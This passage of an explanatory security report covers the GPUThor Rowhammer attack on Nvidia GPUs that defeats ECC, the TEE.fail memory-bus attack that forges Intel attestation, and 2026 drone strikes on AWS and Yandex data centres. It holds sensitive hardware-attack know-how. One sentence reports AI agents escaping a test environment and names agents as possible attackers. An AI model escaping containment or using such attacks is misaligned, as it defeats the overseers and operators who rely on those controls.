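| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 |

The headline figure from this work, 23,500 times more flips than GPUHammer, compares the new attack on an A5000 with the old attack's published result on an A6000. On the same card, the new attack produced between 143 and 2,602 times more flips. Its flip rate on the A5000 is close to the 550,000 per gigabyte that one of the strongest attacks on DDR4 has reached.

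More flips also make an attack faster. With ECC off, an attacker using GPUHammer's pattern needed 21.9 hours to take over the host through an A6000, nearly all of it spent looking for a flip in a useful place. With GPUThor, the takeover took 1.1 minutes.

The important change for ECC was that flips now landed close together. Across the four cards, the researchers found 387 cases of two flips and two cases of three flips within 16 bytes, the block size they believe the ECC protects. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the pairs and both triples.

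### What happened with ECC switched on

The researchers could test ECC only on the A6000 in their own laboratory, because the cloud provider hosting the other three cards did not let them enable it. Hammering four banks on the A6000 produced 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, about one per hour of hammering, and one triple flip that the card logged as a successful correction. In August, The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reported a lower rate of one uncorrectable error every two hours, from a day of hammering a single bank.

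Each uncorrectable error stops every program on the card and forces a reset, which is enough to deny service to other users. If a cloud company takes 0.3 hours to bring a server back and the attacker starts again at once, the server is down for about 5.5 hours a day. After each error the card also replaces the damaged row with a spare, but it has only eight spares per bank. The A6000 ran out within 18 hours and marked itself as eligible for replacement. Lin and colleagues note that a dishonest owner could use this to get a new card under warranty.

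The GPUThor paper describes two methods of taking full control of the host with ECC on, but only on the A6000. Two accounts of the attack get this wrong. Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, says the researchers claimed this was possible but could not demonstrate it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says they did it on all four cards.

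One attack uses the triple flip. ECC miscorrects it and nothing crashes, so the attacker can continue with the method from GPUBreach. The attack works even with the IOMMU on.

The second method uses double flips, which are much more common. ECC detects them, but the driver takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the programs on the GPU, and until then the attacker's program can keep using the corrupted page table. The researchers needed less than one millisecond to give their own process full rights on the host, and it kept those rights after the GPU crashed. Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 were in positions this method could use. It requires the IOMMU to be off, and it assumes that the attacker already knows, by some other means, the location of a particular piece of data in the operating system's memory.

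In both cases the attacker first has to find suitable flips without triggering errors that would crash the card and retire the row. On the A6000 this search took about four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes. The triple-flip result comes from one location on one A6000, so it is unknown how often other A6000s have such a location. The A5000 looks more exposed, with two triple flips in four banks, but nobody has run the attack on it with ECC on.

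### Nvidia's August notice

Nvidia published new guidance on 21 August, four days before the paper came out. According to OSG (2026), a network that pools computing for research in the United States, Nvidia still recommends ECC on every card that supports it, now together with a properly configured IOMMU. Nvidia also advises customers to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review how they share GPUs, and use data-centre products where they need more assurance. OSG adds that neither ECC alone nor a driver update alone fully solves the problem.

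Nvidia says the IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the takeover of the host. It blocks the version that uses double flips. The triple-flip version worked with the IOMMU on, so the IOMMU substantially limits that version only if triple flips remain rare.

The Toronto team planned to release its attack code on 15 November 2026, the first day of the conference where it was presenting the work. It is unconfirmed whether the code has been released. Even if it hasn't, that offers limited protection, because the code for GPUBreach is already public. GPUThor reused that code for its tests with ECC off, replacing the hammering part, and the paper describes the new hammering pattern in detail.

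### Workstation cards and data-centre GPUs

The confirmed results are mostly for workstation cards from Nvidia's 2020 Ampere generation with GDDR6 memory. GPUThor produced no flips on several other cards, including the A10, L4, L40 and the newer RTX 4090. The researchers tested only 1 GB of memory on each of these, using patterns they had developed for other cards. The chips may refresh threatened rows differently, so a new pattern might still cause flips. Tom's Hardware reports that the April attacks worked on most of 25 GDDR6 cards but on none of the tested cards that had the newer GDDR6X or GDDR7.

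The largest AI models run on data-centre GPUs such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of GDDR6. Nobody has publicly shown a Rowhammer attack by a program running on one of these GPUs. GPUThor failed on the one HBM card the Toronto team tried, an A30. The Next Web reports that Nvidia saw no bit flips on cards with HBM2e, a slightly later version than the A30's.

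Rowhammer can still flip bits in HBM. Other researchers have done so in HBM2 chips with special test equipment, after about 20,000 activations. GPUThor's method of keeping repeated requests separate also worked on the A30, although no bits flipped. An attack from an ordinary GPU program would still need a pattern that gets past the refresh protection in these chips.

If somebody finds one, the A100 and later data-centre GPUs would hold up better in one respect, because they can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that ran into it, so other customers' work need not crash. But their ECC still corrects one flip and detects two, so a triple flip could get past it, as happened on the A6000. Press reports that GPUThor's takeover "can still work" on an A100 appear to be based on this inference about the error correction, since the researchers did not report any flips on an A100. Newer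 types of HBM also correct errors inside the memory chip, but attacks on DDR5 have defeated that kind of correction too.

For now, this attack can't reach the weights of the leading models, because they take up terabytes and an A6000 has 48 GB of memory. The cards at risk are more likely to run smaller models for universities, companies and customers of cheaper cloud services.

An attacker also has to run a program on the card, which somebody who only types questions into a chatbot cannot do. Possible attackers include cloud customers and the author of a software package that a researcher downloads and runs without checking. The Next Web adds AI agents, because people often let them run code on machines with GPUs, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 without needing any hardware flaw. In April, Sims knew of no Rowhammer attack outside research.

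### Protecting a shared GPU

The most dependable way to protect customers who do not trust each other is to give each a separate physical card, because one customer's bit flips then cannot reach another's model. The Toronto researchers recommend this, but it costs money because providers share cards to keep them busy. Some data-centre GPUs can be divided into partitions with separate memory, which would be cheaper. GPUBreach did not test partitions, so how well they contain Rowhammer is unknown. Even with a separate card, a malicious program that a customer downloads can still try to take over the host.

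ECC is still worth its overhead even though GPUThor can defeat it. On the A6000, ECC turned an attack of about one minute into one that needs days of preparation. Most of the thousands of flips that GPUThor causes in a bank are single-bit errors, which ECC corrects and counts. A sudden rise in that count can warn the operator that somebody may be hammering the memory, a warning that isn't available with ECC off.

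Monitoring has gaps. The error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand corrections and then almost stops rising, so an operator has to react to the first increase rather than rely on the total. Replacement of damaged rows is another warning sign, but a triple flip does not trigger a replacement. The attacker can also read the error counter. The Toronto team used it, along with small delays when the card reports a correction, to find where bits had flipped.

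Operators should also check that the IOMMU is on and enforcing its limits, because it then stops GDDRHammer, GeForge and the double-flip version of GPUThor from reaching the host. This matters beyond the one server, since an intruder with full control of the host can go on to attack the server's BMC through flaws like the one in MegaRAC. Resetting the GPU and reloading the model from a clean copy removes flipped bits, but not an intruder in the host or its firmware.

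A lasting fix requires new memory hardware. One option is stronger ECC that can correct several flips at once, though it uses more memory and reduces speed. Another is to count activations for each row, so that decoys can't push a row off a short list. A third, refresh management, gives the memory extra time for protective refreshes when a bank is unusually busy. The GDDR6 standard already includes refresh management, and the Toronto researchers suspect that some GDDR6X chips use it, which might explain why their attack failed on GDDR6X.

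## Reading encrypted memory with physical access

An intruder who takes over a server through its BMC or its GPU can normally read everything in the server's memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature meant to stop even such an intruder, or the machine's owner, from reading or altering a program's data. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that recovers secrets from the TEEs of current Intel and AMD servers. The attacker needs a device that costs less than $1,000 and physical access to the server. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research, so it counts as "shown in a laboratory".

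### What a TEE promises

A company that rents an ordinary cloud server has to trust the provider, whose administrators can read the server's memory. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a trusted execution environment (TEE) as a way to divide that trust. The cloud provider runs the chip, a processor maker such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data. The provider can still switch the machine off but should not be able to see what it is computing.

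Intel's older TEE, SGX, protects part of a program, called an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that behaves like a separate server), so customers can use them without rewriting their software. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have a similar mode called Confidential Computing. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* lists training proprietary AI models and protecting encrypted chats among the uses of TEEs.

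Data inside the processor is unencrypted. An encryption engine on the path to the memory modules encrypts everything that leaves the chip (Intel, 2025). In a typical set-up, the processor generates the keys itself, and no software can read them. Different virtual machines can have different keys. If the provider's software tries to read a TDX customer's memory, the processor returns a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext (the encrypted data). AMD's newest server processors have a comparable feature called Ciphertext Hiding.

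### Checking a machine from a distance

Encryption is of little use to customers who cannot tell whether it is switched on. Attestation lets them check, usually in these steps:

1. The customer sends the TEE a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
2. The machine produces a report containing a fingerprint of the software in the TEE, the firmware version, the random number and often a public key that the software has just created.
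3. The machine signs the report with its attestation key. A chain of certificates from the chip maker shows that this key belongs to a genuine processor.
4. The customer checks the signature and certificates, compares the fingerprint with that of the expected software and confirms that the firmware is current. Intel's best grade is "UpToDate".
5. The customer encrypts the data with the public key from the report and sends it.

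Attestation depends on keeping the signing keys secret. On an Intel server, the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) signs the attestation key, and an Intel certificate certifies the PCK. For both SGX and TDX, a small enclave written by Intel handles the PCK. That enclave's data sits in the same memory modules as other software's data, under the same kind of encryption, so a flaw in the encryption could also undermine the attestation that is supposed to reveal such flaws.

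A valid report shows that a chip is genuine and which software it runs, but not who owns the machine or which building it is in.

### The same value gives the same ciphertext

Intel encrypts memory with a method called AES-XTS, which takes account of the address where the data is stored. In simplified form, the ciphertext *C* of some data *P* at address *A* is

T = E₂(A), and C = E₁(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T.

E₁ and E₂ stand for encryption with two secret keys, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits. Because T depends on the address, the same value gives different ciphertexts at different addresses. But nothing else in the formula changes between writes, so the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext until the key changes.

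Suppose a program stores a yes-or-no answer at one address, where "yes" encrypts to 7F3A and "no" to C210. An attacker watching the memory sees 7F3A, C210, C210, 7F3A. They cannot decrypt these values, but they know that the first and fourth answers were the same. If they also know that the first answer is always "yes", they can read the whole sequence and every later answer at that address. Intel warns that an attacker who sees the ciphertext many times can build such a dictionary for each line of memory.

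A dictionary is practical only if the data has few likely values. The processor encrypts 16 bytes at a time, or eight 16-bit model weights, and the same eight will rarely recur. An observer therefore could not simply look up a model's weights. Cryptographic keys are easier to recover, because programs use them a few bits at a time.

Encryption that adds a fresh random number or counter to each write would prevent an attacker from building the dictionary. "Yes" might become 7F3A the first time and 09BE the next. The processor needs the same number to decrypt the data, so it has to store that number. If every 64-byte line of memory came with an eight-byte counter, a server with a terabyte of memory would need another 128 GB for the counters. The processor would also need time to fetch the counters and to check that nobody had put back an old counter together with old data.

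On PCs, Intel's SGX varied the encryption with every write and could detect replayed data. Chuang, Seto and colleagues write in *TEE.fail* that Intel dropped these protections from the server version to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. According to De Meulemeester and Wilke's *BadRAM* slides, Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned the stronger cryptography.

Programmers can add randomness to their own data, but Intel notes that they have to do so at every write and find room for the extra bytes. Adding it once only makes the dictionary larger.

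### The experiment

Chuang and colleagues used an interposer, a circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and exposes the signals passing through. Lee, Jung and colleagues had already used this approach in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* to spy on an enclave by recording which addresses it used. Chuang and colleagues cite a price of about $170,000 for equipment of that kind, but their set-up cost less than $1,000. They built it from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and recorded the signals with an outdated logic analyser. It was the first such attack on DDR5, the memory in current servers.

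The equipment could record only one memory channel, while an Intel server with TDX has at least 16. The researchers therefore used their control of the operating system to place the data they wanted on the recorded channel. It is fair to assume an attacker has this control, since a TEE is supposed to keep data safe from a hostile operating system.

They then waited for the machine to sign something. The signing program processes its secret key in small groups of bits, and for each group it uses one entry from a short table of precomputed results. For four-bit groups, for example, the table has 16 entries. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of each entry as the program filled the table. During the signing, they matched the ciphertext they saw at each step to an entry to identify the corresponding bits of the key. They needed only one signature to recover the key this way.

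Programmers write signing code to take the same time whatever the key, because differences in timing can leak secrets. The attack also worked on this "constant-time" code, because it relies on the values in memory rather than on timing. Ciphertext Hiding didn't stop the attack either, because it prevents software from reading the ciphertext, but not a device attached to the memory.

On a fifth-generation Intel Xeon server with "UpToDate" status, the researchers recovered the Provisioning Certification Key. They could then sign any SGX or TDX report, on any computer, with no TEE running. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 assessment by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says that the attack takes about 15 minutes and that a forged report with nonsensical fingerprints passed Intel's check at the highest grade.

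The AMD result was narrower. On a Zen 5 server, the researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, inside a protected virtual machine. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk credits TEE.fail with extracting attestation keys from both Intel and AMD systems, but Chuang and colleagues describe doing this only on Intel.

Other researchers have since broken AMD's attestation on an older generation of processors, EPYC Milan, using only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how the attack extracts the secret seed behind the chip's attestation key. Operators can keep out an interposer by locking the room, but that does not stop a software attack.

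### Passing off another computer's GPU as one's own

An AI service that uses a protected virtual machine and a protected GPU produces a report for each. The GPU's report shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU in confidential mode answered the customer's challenge, but it does not by itself show that this GPU is in the computer that will do the work. For that, the customer relies on the software in the virtual machine, which should request a report only from the GPU attached to it. The virtual machine's report, which comes from the processor, is the evidence that this software is running.

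An attacker who can forge the processor's report doesn't have to run that software. They can forward the customer's challenge to a genuine GPU in another computer and pass on the answer. Both reports pass verification, and the customer sends the data to a machine with no protection.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on two applications, a host for programmers' notebooks and a front end for a language model. Both used dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala for running software in TDX. The researchers did not extract a key from the GPU or read its memory. An interposer in a memory slot could not reach a data-centre GPU's high-bandwidth memory, but an attacker who can persuade the customer to send the data elsewhere does not need to reach it.

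### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two related attacks on servers with the older DDR4 memory had come out a few weeks earlier. One of them, WireTap, was by members of the same team and also recorded ciphertext passively. It recovered an SGX attestation key in under 45 minutes with equipment that again cost less than $1,000. TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, and so to TDX and the newest AMD processors.

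Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with the memory instead of only observing its traffic. KU Leuven puts the cost of its interposer at less than 50 euros. The device makes an address that the attacker controls lead to the same physical memory as an address that the TEE uses. The attacker can then save a piece of ciphertext and put it back later. Because the key and the address have not changed, the old ciphertext decrypts normally, and the program carries on with outdated data. For instance, an attacker could reset a program's count of password attempts to zero. On SGX, the researchers could also read and write protected memory at will.

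After the 2024 attack BadRAM created such double addresses for about $10, Intel and AMD added a startup check to prevent them. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally during that check, and according to The Hacker News (2025) the attacker later turns on the redirection with a switch.

Intel recommends a further protection against this, called cryptographic integrity, on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. The processor stores a short tag with each 64-byte line and checks it whenever it reads the line, which detects data that has been altered or moved. It does not detect an old line put back with its old tag. The tags also take space from ECC, which makes the memory less reliable. They do not protect against WireTap or TEE.fail, because these attacks change no data.

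### The makers' reply

Intel and AMD both say their TEEs were never meant to withstand this kind of attack. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), published on the day of the disclosure, lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as the platforms concerned and says the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement". AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel also declined to issue a CVE, a public entry like the one for the MegaRAC flaw, after the two earlier DDR4 attacks.

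The position is consistent with Intel's technical documents. In a table in its paper on memory protection, Intel promises confidentiality, integrity and replay protection against software attacks, but only partial confidentiality and no replay protection against physical attacks. "Partial" means that the encryption works against somebody who sees the ciphertext once, such as a thief who removes a memory module, but not against somebody who can watch it change. Intel says it stated these limits as early as 2021.

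The marketing is worded much less carefully. Intel's 2026 Platform Security Report advertises "end-to-end protection for sensitive AI workloads", and an Intel white paper on TDX describes cloud services that run "without exposing tenant data to adversaries". Neither phrase is strictly false if "adversaries" means people who attack through software, but a customer could easily take the word to include a dishonest technician.

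In *Breaking the Root of Trust*, written for Intel seven months after TEE.fail, Bryant (2026) discusses attempts to break the isolation that confidential computing provides and says that outsiders have found no such issues on Intel's latest platforms. Yet Intel's own notice had listed Xeon 6 among the affected platforms. Bryant's statement can be true only if physical attacks are excluded, and the article does not mention that exception.

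A more serious problem is that many customers use TEEs because they do not trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anybody join with their own server if it passes attestation. Intel's advice to rely on the operator's physical security makes no sense there, because the operator is the possible attacker. An attacker can buy a server, open it at home and recover one key, without breaking into a data centre. The WireTap team used a forged attestation report to join the test network of Secret Network, one such project, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys. According to the Ritual engineer, every network that published a response to these attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so.

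The case is less clear for large cloud companies, which employ guards and control access to their machines. An interposer attack by the company itself would involve several people, any of whom might talk. The Ritual engineer quotes Dionna Glaze, who formerly worked on confidential computing at Google, as saying that the purpose of confidential computing is to make compelled disclosure of customers' data "technically too expensive". On that view, a TEE doesn't have to be unbreakable. TEE.fail weakens this argument by cutting the price of the equipment by more than 99%, but doesn't refute it, because a company that attacks its own customers still runs the same risk of exposure.

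It also assumes that the customer's machine really is in the cloud company's building, which an ordinary attestation report does not show.

### Proving who runs the machine

No processor maker has announced a server whose memory encryption would stop these attacks. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update, which changes the processor's internal instructions, cannot alter the encryption engine in current chips. In the 2026 revision of its memory-protection paper, Intel promises no more protection against physical attacks than it did in the 2025 version. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

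The 2026 changes instead add evidence of who runs the machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) sets out a draft format for a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. The statement contains an identifier that also appears in the machine's attestation evidence. A customer who trusts a given cloud company, for example, can check that the two identifiers match.

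This helps even against an attacker who has stolen a key. Intel's certificate ties each key to one machine's identifier, so reports forged with a key from the attacker's own server carry that server's identifier, and no cloud company will have signed a statement for it. If the statement weren't required, the attacker could forge a passing report with a key from any genuine Intel machine.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor applies the same idea to SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and CCA, which is Arm's TEE. An organisation issues its own certificates for the chips it owns. The extra check took about five milliseconds in tests on rented cloud machines. Sakurai could test the Arm version only with data from an emulator. Earlier proposals relied on a separate security chip, which took 300 to 550 milliseconds to respond and can have flaws of its own.

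Another project, Proof of Cloud, sends people to verify where a machine is and records the result in a shared register. That avoids relying on the operator's word, but somebody has to check every processor.

The Ritual engineer compared the large clouds in the first half of 2026 and found wide differences. Google signed nothing that tied a TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machine to its own data centres, so the engineer could run Google's published firmware at home and get a report that looked the same. Google was reportedly working on a fix, and its more restricted service, Confidential Space, already came with a Google signature. Microsoft's Azure vouched for its machines, but customers could not independently verify the layer of Microsoft software beneath their own. AMD offers cloud companies a signing key that identifies them, but other organisations apparently cannot get one. Intel's ownership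 statements are open to any owner. The engineer wrote that the tools for these statements had not yet shipped, but by September Sakurai described the tools as part of Intel's attestation software.

Ownership statements can become outdated. Intel's software makes them valid for five years by default, so a company that sells a server after two years might leave the buyer with three years of false credentials. The company can prevent this by choosing a shorter period or resetting the machine's identifier before the sale. TEE Anchor lets an owner revoke a certificate, but this works only if customers check the revocation list.

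None of these schemes protects customers from the owner. Sakurai does not cover attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines, so the organisation is responsible for keeping them out. Besides trusting the chip maker, customers must now trust a named company's physical security and staff.

### Weights, private queries and verified computation

A developer who wants to run a model on someone else's servers can send the weights encrypted and release the key only to a machine that passes attestation. If the operator is honest and the developer can confirm that the machine is the operator's, this should still protect the weights from other customers, remote administrators and intruders who have taken over the host. They should find only ciphertext, unless the TEE has a software flaw like the one in EPYC Milan.

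If the operator is dishonest, the claim fails completely. The operator forges a report, receives the key and copies the weights. The developer may see nothing unusual, and replacing the server afterwards does not undo the theft. An honest company with one dishonest technician is an intermediate case. The technician could recover a key in perhaps fifteen minutes at the server and use it later from another place, under the identity of a machine the company owns, so the developer would also see a valid ownership statement.

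Whether queries stay private depends on the same conditions. Some AI services promise that even they cannot read what users type. With a forged report, the service could read each question and alter the answers. The demonstration on the language-model front end shows that this is possible with real software, although its users would have been protected if the operator had been honest. The TEE is still useful for users worried about hackers rather than the service itself.

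Verified computation is the hardest case because the operator being checked controls the hardware and has a reason to cheat. A customer may want proof that a provider ran the large model it charged for, or a regulator may want proof that a training run stayed within agreed limits. The proof cannot rely on the operator's honesty, because that is what it is meant to establish. On the affected Intel servers, a signed report alone is no longer good evidence if the operator can open the machine. An ownership statement does not help, because the customer or regulator already knows who the owner is.

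Running the same job with several independent operators and comparing the results would help, since one honest operator is enough to expose a false answer. The Ritual engineer points out that this makes secrecy worse, because each additional operator that holds the weights or the queries could also leak them.

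## Drone strikes on data centres in 2026

In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres. In the autumn Russia and Ukraine struck each other's data centres. All these attacks count as "seen in the field". The table lists what the operators have confirmed.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Operator's account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Drones directly struck two AWS sites |
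| 2 March | Bahrain | A drone strike nearby damaged an AWS site |
| April | Bahrain | Disruption at more AWS sites took the whole region offline |
| 23 September | Kyiv | A Russian attack destroyed a MiroHost data centre |
| 8 October | Sasovo, Russia | A Yandex site stopped completely after a fire |
| 9 October | Kaluga, Russia | A drone attack disabled several modules of a Yandex site |
| 11 October | Vladimir, Russia | Yandex shut down a whole site after a drone attack |

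### Fire, power and water

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. AWS at first wrote only that "objects" had struck a data centre in the UAE and caused "sparks and fire", according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. AWS gave the time as about 4:30 am Pacific time on 1 March, or 4:30 pm in the UAE. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* puts the strikes before sunrise, perhaps because of the time difference. Nearly 36 hours after first reporting trouble, AWS confirmed that drones were responsible, according to The Stack.

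A data centre that loses mains power normally switches to its own generators, but here the fire department shut off both while it fought the fire. AWS then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. Its later status message, preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), lists structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, further damage from the water used to fight the fire. Servers that the drone and the flames had missed could still lose power or get wet. In Bahrain the drone struck near the AWS site without hitting it, and AWS first noticed the damage as a local power problem.

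AWS kept raising its estimate of how long repairs would take. On 1 March it expected to need several hours. A day later it expected at least a day, because it had to repair the buildings, the cooling and the power supply and make sure staff could work there safely. By 30 April it expected several months, according to MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a notice from a database company with customers in both regions.

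### Why one spare zone was not enough

AWS divides its cloud into regions and each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres built to fail independently of other zones. The UAE region has three zones. Services that use several zones keep copies of their data in each, and when one zone fails, they send its traffic to the rest.

Spreading a service across three zones works well against ordinary accidents. Suppose each zone is out of action on one day in 1,000, and the outages are unrelated. At least two zones would then be out together on about three days in a million, or roughly once in 900 years. But outages caused by drones sent to the same area in the same week are related, so this estimate doesn't apply to them. The zones also have to be fairly close together, because copying every change over a long distance would slow the service down. A drone that can cross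 the Gulf to reach one zone can therefore probably reach them all.

The loss of a second zone causes problems with capacity and data storage that the loss of the first does not. If each zone normally uses two-thirds of its servers, two zones can do the work of three by running at full load, but a single zone can do only half of it. Many databases keep one copy in each of three zones and treat a change as saved once two zones have recorded it. They can therefore keep saving changes after losing one zone but not after losing two, and the remaining copy may not have the latest changes.

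Events in the UAE followed the same pattern as these simplified examples. After the first zone failed, most AWS services moved their traffic elsewhere and began to recover, according to a status message copied in IsDown's *Increased error rates UAE* (2026). Then the second zone failed. AWS reported that the third was running normally, but some services there had trouble because they depended on the other two. AWS engineers had to change the software of the company's main storage service so that it could work with what was left.

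AWS's Bahrain region failed more slowly. It lost one zone in March, and AWS began urging customers to leave. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that most had left by the time disruption to a second zone took the region offline in April. The design worked as intended in that case, since the remaining zones gave customers some weeks to leave. Centrum.cz's *Cloud není připraven na válku* reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard also announced a missile strike on the Bahrain site on 21 July. AWS has not publicly confirmed the strike.

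On 15 September AWS said it could not restore anything that customers had stored only in the Bahrain region, or only in the UAE zone mec1-az2. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reproduces both statements. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones. It said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

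Customers in Bahrain who followed the usual advice to spread their data over several zones could still have lost it. Backups in the same region did not help either. Twelve days before the AWS statement, MongoDB had told its customers that they could neither move their Bahrain databases nor restore them from backups there. AWS said most customers had set up again in other regions, but it has not disclosed how much data was lost.

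### A reserve abroad

Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres began on 23 September. One strike destroyed the Kyiv site of MiroHost, which registers internet domains and hosts websites. Its president, Oleksandr Olshansky, told Stokel-Walker for *Scientific American* that he had arrived to find a column of black smoke and a police cordon. The staff were in a shelter elsewhere. Only about one customer in twenty was affected, because MiroHost had already reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia to replace its Ukrainian machines.

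The figure is the company's own, and websites are among the easier workloads to move. But unlike many AWS customers, MiroHost had booked reserve capacity outside the war zone before anyone needed it. This was expensive, as the company in effect doubled its computing capacity, according to Olshansky.

By 8 October Russian forces had damaged or destroyed data centres of at least eight Ukrainian companies, some of them more than once, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). The Russian defence ministry claimed that these centres processed intelligence for the Ukrainian army. Iran had given a similar reason for striking AWS. Such claims are hard to check from outside, but they can be plausible. Ukraine's Delta battlefield system, for example, runs on a public cloud, as RUSI points out.

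### What happened at Yandex

Yandex is Russia's largest technology company and runs a search engine, a taxi service, a cloud business and its own AI models. After the fire at Sasovo, it told cloud customers to move their work from the zone there to other zones. The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* reports that the outage also limited customers' ability to create the new virtual machines they would have needed for the move. Drones struck Kaluga the next day and Vladimir two nights later.

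The three sites are more than 200 km apart, so no ordinary fire, flood or local power cut would have affected two of them, but all three were within reach of Ukrainian drones. Yandex had five data centres in total. A source quoted in UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* said that losing one would not necessarily be critical, losing two would cause serious problems, and losing three could endanger the core services. Taxi and food-delivery services returned on 19 October.

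On 10 November Yandex announced that it had restored 97.16% of its cloud customers' data and that the remaining 2.84% was permanently lost. According to Stolyarov, in *Russia's Yandex says nearly 3% of cloud customer data lost after attacks*, the company blamed both critical damage to equipment and customers who had made no backups on its platform. Yandex then turned on backups by default for new virtual machines, evidently accepting that leaving the decision to customers had not worked well. It has also opened a new availability zone at an undisclosed location.

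The greatest uncertainty concerns the supercomputers. Yandex uses three to train AI models, and two of them, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, were in Sasovo. Chervonenkis has 1,592 Nvidia A100 GPUs, according to Yandex's *Supercomputers*, and Lyapunov has 1,096, according to ICT.Moscow's *Lyapunov* (2021), for a total of 2,688. The third, Galushkin, was in Vladimir.

In mid-October four computing specialists told the Russian science outlet T-invariant that they were convinced the strikes had seriously damaged Yandex's computing capacity. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) gives their reasoning in English. Yandex cools many of its servers with outside air, which fans draw in through filters and blow past the circuit boards. Smoke could have come in the same way. Soot contains carbon, which conducts electricity, so particles that settle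 between closely spaced contacts can short-circuit them. Other products of the fire can corrode the metal. By the specialists' account, cleaning could take months and replacing ruined chips could take years.

Yandex contradicted this on 26 October, saying that none of the three machines had been damaged and that it was moving them to new sites, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026). It gave no restart date.

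Yandex could inspect the machines, while the specialists had to reason from the cooling design and the fires. But the company had customers and shareholders to reassure, and no independent party has confirmed its statement. Corrosion can take time to cause a fault, so the best evidence that the machines are intact would be that they run normally again under full load. Even if they are intact, the strikes stopped them from training anything for at least two weeks.

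The drones' target in Sasovo is also unclear. Since 2014 the data centre has occupied former premises of Sasta, a machine-tool factory that is under Western sanctions and provides a production base for defence companies. The strike hit the factory's grounds. Ukraine did not officially comment at the time, but President Zelensky came close to an admission that day, saying that Russia was hitting Ukrainian data centres and "we are responding", according to Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. The strikes on two more Yandex sites within three days make it less likely that the Sasovo data centre was hit by accident, but do not rule it out.

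### What an AI developer cannot move

Someone who runs a website can copy its software and data to servers in another country. A company that offers a finished AI model can do much the same with the weights if it can find enough free GPUs there.

A training run is harder to move. Chervonenkis consists of 199 networked servers with eight GPUs each. A developer that lost a cluster like that would need another of similar size to continue the run, even with a checkpoint stored elsewhere. Keeping a second cluster in reserve, as MiroHost did with its servers, would roughly double what an AI company spends on its most expensive equipment.

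The reserve could do less urgent work that the company would drop in an emergency. Yandex already does something similar every day. A manager told Forbes that an automatic system switches some of the company's servers to training in the evening, when users send fewer requests, and back to handling requests during the day.

Yandex could physically move its clusters partly because they are small. The two Sasovo machines together draw about 0.9 megawatts, while the Kaluga data centre has a design capacity of 63 megawatts. The largest AI sites are much bigger. The original plan for Stargate UAE, which Iran has explicitly threatened, was for a campus of ten square miles, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The UAE is now reportedly reviewing the project. Building so much in one place makes each unit of computing cheaper,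 but Stein (2026), in *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure*, argues that cheap drones are turning this concentration into a security risk.

Damaged chips may also be hard to replace. The A100 is an American design, and export controls prevent Yandex from simply ordering more. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*, Yandex would have to train future models on Chinese equipment if the machines were lost. Operators elsewhere do not face the same restrictions, but one of T-invariant's specialists pointed to a worldwide backlog for chips and other components, which would delay their replacements too.

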